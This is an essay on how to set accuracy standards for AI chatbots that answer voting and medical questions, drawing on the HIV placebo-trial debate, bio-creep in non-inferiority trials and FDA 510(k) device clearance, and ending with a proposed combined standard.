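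An error rate of 12% looks like great progress compared with the chatbots of 2024, but poor compared with a state's election website. *AI and Elections* (2026), from the nonprofit States United, explains that the website is the better standard because the office that publishes a registration deadline also administers it, so changes appear there first. States United concedes that state sites vary in quality, but no other kind of source has the same legal responsibility for getting a state's rules right.

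De la Fuente and colleagues built their answer key largely from official sources, so an official website would score close to 100% almost by definition. This is less unfair than judging Wikipedia against itself, because an election office is the authority on its own deadlines. But the researchers did not watch voters use the websites, and some voters would surely have missed or misread the information.

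Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues for a lower standard in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026). "It is important to think about what is the alternative," he says, since few voters will spend hours in the county clerk's office. A year earlier he would have told voters to use an internet search instead, but he thinks AI tools are becoming more accurate.

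Velez was talking about choosing candidates, and his point is a good one there. No official website can tell people which candidate shares their values, and finding out for themselves can take a long time. A Baltimore voter told the newspaper that he had spent about 20 hours on research before the last election he voted in and one hour this time, with Claude's help. But a voter can usually find a registration deadline on the state's website in a few minutes. An imperfect summary of 61 candidates for governor can therefore be excusable even though a wrong deadline from the same chatbot is hard to excuse.

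Chatbots can also send people to the better source. States United found no factual errors in 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI in early 2026, down from error rates of 8.2% and 6.9% a few months before. But ChatGPT mentioned the state's election site in only 39% of its answers. It did so in 88% of answers about the nearest polling place, where a chatbot that doesn't know the person's address has to refer them to the state's lookup tool, compared with 34% of answers to other questions. ChatGPT could presumably mention the site more often, which would make the gap between the chatbot and the website matter less.

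### Better than nothing

People sometimes defend an AI model by comparing it with having no source at all. That comparison is right for someone who has nowhere else to turn, but it is very easy for a model to do better than nothing. In Wu and colleagues' study of medical cases, even the worst system did so, although its advice could have caused severe harm in about a quarter of cases.

This comparison also loses the main advantage of a relative standard, that nobody has to set a penalty for wrong answers. If the alternative is no answer, someone has to decide how much worse it is to be misinformed than uninformed. A model that is right 60% of the time is better than no answer if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but not if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm. Whether a model is "better than nothing" therefore depends on the penalty, and choosing a penalty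 sets a fixed standard.

A wrong answer can also be worse than no answer because it can stop people from looking for the right one. A voter who doesn't know the registration deadline may ask a neighbor or phone the county, but a voter who has read a wrong date has no reason to keep looking.

### The HIV trials

Medical researchers argued over a similar defense in the 1990s. In 1994, a trial in the United States and France found that the drug zidovudine cut the risk that a woman with HIV would pass the virus to her baby from 25% with a placebo to about 8%. Women took the drug for weeks during pregnancy and received it intravenously during labor, and their babies took it for six weeks after birth. The treatment cost about $800, far more than most poor countries could pay. Researchers therefore organized trials of shorter, cheaper courses, mostly in Africa, and in many of them the comparison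 group received a placebo.

Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the consumer group Public Citizen, attacked these trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997. They argued that researchers already knew how to prevent many of the infections that would occur in the placebo groups. The local standard of care was no treatment because of the drug's price, not because doctors had judged it to be good medicine. In their view, researchers should have compared the short course with the long one to see whether it worked about as well.

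Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who then led the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, defended the trials in the same journal. Health ministries that couldn't afford the long course needed to know whether the short one was better than no treatment, which was what women were already getting. A comparison with the long course might not have told them, because nobody knew how well the long course worked among women who were often anemic and usually breastfed. If the short course had done somewhat worse, it could still have been well worth having, or it could have been useless. Defenders also said the women who received a placebo were no worse off than they would have been without the trial.

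The trials produced useful results. In Thailand, a short course cut infections from about 19% to 9%, and researchers then stopped giving placebos in several other trials. But the critics' design was workable too. Another trial in Thailand compared shorter and longer courses without a placebo. The shortest course was clearly worse than the longest, but two intermediate courses did about as well as the longest.

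The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki*, the best-known code of ethics for medical research, is now mostly in line with the critics' view. It requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one. They may use a placebo if no proven treatment exists, or if there are compelling scientific reasons and participants who go without the best proven treatment face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm. The second exception would be hard to apply to a trial in which babies could catch HIV. People still disagree about whether "best proven" means the best anywhere in the world or the best that a country can provide.

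Both sides had a point because they were answering different questions. A placebo trial shows whether a treatment helps people who now have no treatment, which a health ministry needs to know. It doesn't show that the researchers have met their obligations to the people in it. Likewise, a company can show that its chatbot helps people who have no doctor, but that doesn't excuse a dangerous answer it could easily have prevented. The company has less of an excuse than the researchers did, because directing a voter to an official website costs almost nothing.

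### How standards loosen in steps

A comparison can also become too easy over time, without anyone choosing a bad source. Suppose a company replaces its current system whenever a cheaper or faster one has an error rate no more than 2 percentage points higher.

| Invented case | Error rate | Compared with the previous system | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 10% | – | – |
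| First replacement | 12% | Passes | Passes |
| Second replacement | 14% | Passes | Fails |
| Third replacement | 16% | Passes | Fails |
| Fourth replacement | 18% | Passes | Fails |
| Fifth replacement | 20% | Passes | Fails |

After five steps, the error rate has doubled, even though each replacement passed its comparison with the system before it. Comparing each replacement with the original as well would have stopped the decline at 12%.

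The table assumes that the company knows the true error rates, but in practice it has to estimate them from a test. In a proper non-inferiority test, even the worst plausible difference has to fall within the margin, so a system that is truly 2 points worse has only a 2.5% chance of passing. If the company only checked whether the measured difference fell within the margin, that system would pass about half the time. A system with a smaller loss is still likely to pass a proper test if the test is large enough. With about 20,000 questions for each system, a replacement that is wrong 11% of the time has roughly a 90% chance of passing when the original is wrong 10% of the time.

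A poorly run trial can have the same effect as a loose margin. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment as non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. In a trial of a chatbot against search, this switching would happen if people in the search group read AI summaries and people in the chatbot group looked things up on Google. If search is wrong 10% of the time, the chatbot is wrong 15% of the time, and a fifth of each group uses the other tool, the measured gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3.

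### Drift in drug trials

Medical researchers call this drift bio-creep. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, estimated how well the margins in 174 trials guard against it. They assumed that 69% of the new treatments entering such trials are less effective than the old ones. In the median trial, a treatment that passed would then have a 56% chance of being less effective. If only half of the new treatments entering trials were less effective, the average chance would be 36%. The study shows that most margins would let through many slightly worse treatments, but it doesn't show that treatments are actually getting worse, because the 69% is an assumption.

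Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated what might follow. Each series began with a trial of an effective drug against placebo, followed by ten trials in which a new drug had to show that it kept at least half of an existing drug's benefit. Drift was rare as long as a drug worked equally well from one trial to the next. Under most assumptions they tried, fewer than 2% of the series ended with a useless drug being approved, and the highest figure was 6%.

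In the simulations, it made little difference whether each new drug was compared with the best existing drug or the one that was easiest to beat, partly because the margin depended on the older drug's benefit over placebo. A weaker drug has less benefit to lose, so the margin against it is tighter. Comparisons between AI and other sources usually don't adjust the margin this way. A 2-point margin is the same size whether the other source is wrong 5% of the time or 30%, so a company gains a lot by choosing the less accurate source.

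Drift became more common when the drugs' effects changed between trials. When the share of patients who could benefit fell steadily from 95% to 45%, a useless drug was approved in up to 16% of the series. Something similar can happen to AI models because facts change. In de la Fuente and colleagues' test, 20% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's English answers relied on past elections. A model that beat search in 2024 may do worse than search by 2026, so a successor that matches it then may also do worse than search.

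The usual remedy is to keep checking against the original evidence. *A victim of its own progress*, which is about migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the older drug's trials against placebo. For AI, that would mean regularly testing new systems against sources outside the company, since the latest in-house model may itself have become less accurate.

### Devices cleared as equivalent

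US regulation of medical devices is a closer parallel to Google's "on par" claim. Under a process called 510(k), a company can often sell a new device without a clinical trial by persuading the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The older device may have reached the market the same way.

*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the ancestry of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015 as equivalent to earlier devices. Surgeons implant these meshes to support weak tissue. The chains of equivalence ran through 400 other devices, and 97% of those descended from six meshes sold before 1976, when companies didn't yet have to prove that devices were safe or effective. Of the 74 new meshes with known ancestors, 12 descended from meshes that manufacturers had recalled over serious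 design or material flaws. The new meshes didn't necessarily share those flaws, but the clearance process offered no good way to find out.

A series of comparisons can also end with a product very different from the first. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a test that identifies where in the body a cancer began. The FDA cleared the test in 2008 as equivalent to software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders, which the agency had cleared as equivalent to a kit that screened people for illegal drugs. All three used a computer program to compare samples with a database.

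A company can also base a new medical device on several earlier ones. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) describes a metal-on-metal hip implant that combined features of three earlier devices. Because each of the three seemed safe, the combination reached the market without clinical testing. It shed particles, and the manufacturer had to recall it. According to *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), the implant had 95 ancestors. An AI company could similarly choose an easy competitor for each quality, comparing its model's accuracy with a forum's, its safety with an older model's and its completeness with a featured snippet's.

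*Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) defends the process as the right approach for most devices. About 98% of devices that need FDA review before sale go through it, and requiring a full clinical trial for every minor change would delay many useful products. Lefkovich and Rothenberg say most academics trust the process when a company compares a new device directly with a single older one. They disagree about whether the flaws undermine the whole process or only its use for risky and complex devices. By that reasoning, a light comparison may be enough for a small update to a chatbot, but not for a new product that gives medical advice.

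### A combined standard

A standard could guard against all of these problems by combining comparisons with a fixed limit. It would have four parts:

1. Before testing, the company names several comparison sources, including the best one within users' reach, and commits to publishing the results for all of them.
2. It reports added errors separately from avoided ones.
3. It reports results for each group of users that might fare differently.
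4. It keeps dangerous errors below a fixed rate, however badly the other sources do.

No regulator or company appears to apply all of this proposal to AI answers, but drug regulators already use parts of it. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) says that a company claiming its drug is about as good as another should usually compare it with the best available treatment. The company must also set the margin in advance, because a margin chosen afterward could have been picked to fit the results.

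The table shows why one comparison isn't enough. Suppose a new model gets 60 of 1,000 questions about voting wrong.

| Invented case, 1,000 questions | Source's wrong answers | Errors the model adds | Errors the model avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's older model | 120 | 15 | 75 |
| Search engine | 90 | 25 | 55 |
| Official website | 20 | 50 | 10 |

Using only the top row, the company could advertise that it has halved the number of errors. But the bottom row shows that people who would have used the official website are worse off. This gives the company a reason to link to the official website on the 50 questions that the model gets wrong and the website gets right, and on similar ones. It doesn't necessarily justify withdrawing the model, which still helps people who would have used a search engine.

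The European Medicines Agency considers the best design scientifically to be a trial with three groups, which take the new drug, an established drug or a placebo. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo, something is probably wrong with the trial, and finding that the new drug is "no worse" than the established one means little. The agency warns that such trials are often hard to justify ethically. Including a group with no source would be much less risky in a study of voting questions, provided the researchers gave everyone the right answers afterward. If people with the official website did no better than people with nothing, the study would be a poor test of the chatbot.

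The third part matters because averages can hide poor results for one group. In de la Fuente and colleagues' test, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. If one question in ten were in Spanish, the overall figure would be 69%, close to the English figure alone. A large gap isn't inevitable, since Muse Spark scored 61% in English and 38% in Spanish, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 89% and 82%.

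### What it would cost

The most obvious objection is the expense. Each extra source and each extra group needs its own large sample, and a company that checks 20 groups will probably find one that seems to do badly just by chance. It is even harder to prove that dangerous errors are rare. To be 95% confident that they make up less than one answer in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 representative answers with no dangerous errors. States United's 402 answers without an error can't rule out a true error rate of 0.7%. Large AI companies can afford these tests, but a small nonprofit with a useful chatbot may not be able to, so the requirements should probably be stricter for chatbots that have more users or cover more dangerous subjects.

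Few comparisons of this kind exist for elections yet. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a planned study comparing VoteMate, an AI assistant that uses ballot and election data from nonpartisan sources, with other tools voters use. The study would be even more useful if those tools included the state's own website.

Another objection is that people may not use the best source within reach. Velez is right that a system shouldn't fail because it can't match hours of research that few voters would do. But the proposal only requires the company to publish the comparison with the best source, not to show that the model is more accurate. The realistic alternative is still the fairest comparison for deciding whether to offer the model at all.

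The fixed limit is the most controversial part because it can lead people to use a source that makes more dangerous errors than the model did. In that case, someone who cares only about the number of people harmed would let the model keep answering.

The argument for a limit on harmful errors is that, without one, a company has little reason to fix an error that other sources also make, such as a wrong dose that appears in both an AI Overview and the web page below it. The company may also control the source its model is compared with, as Google does with its ordinary search results. If the model goes over the limit, the company can keep it running but have it check doses against an official database, decline the questions it tends to get wrong, or refer people to a pharmacist.

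Those repairs won't always be possible, and some people have no pharmacist to ask. The limit is easiest to defend if it covers only dangerous errors that current systems could avoid, which is how Evans and colleagues define negligence. A company could then meet the limit by improving its model, and would rarely have to stop the model from answering. Someone other than the company should decide which errors count as dangerous and what current systems can do.
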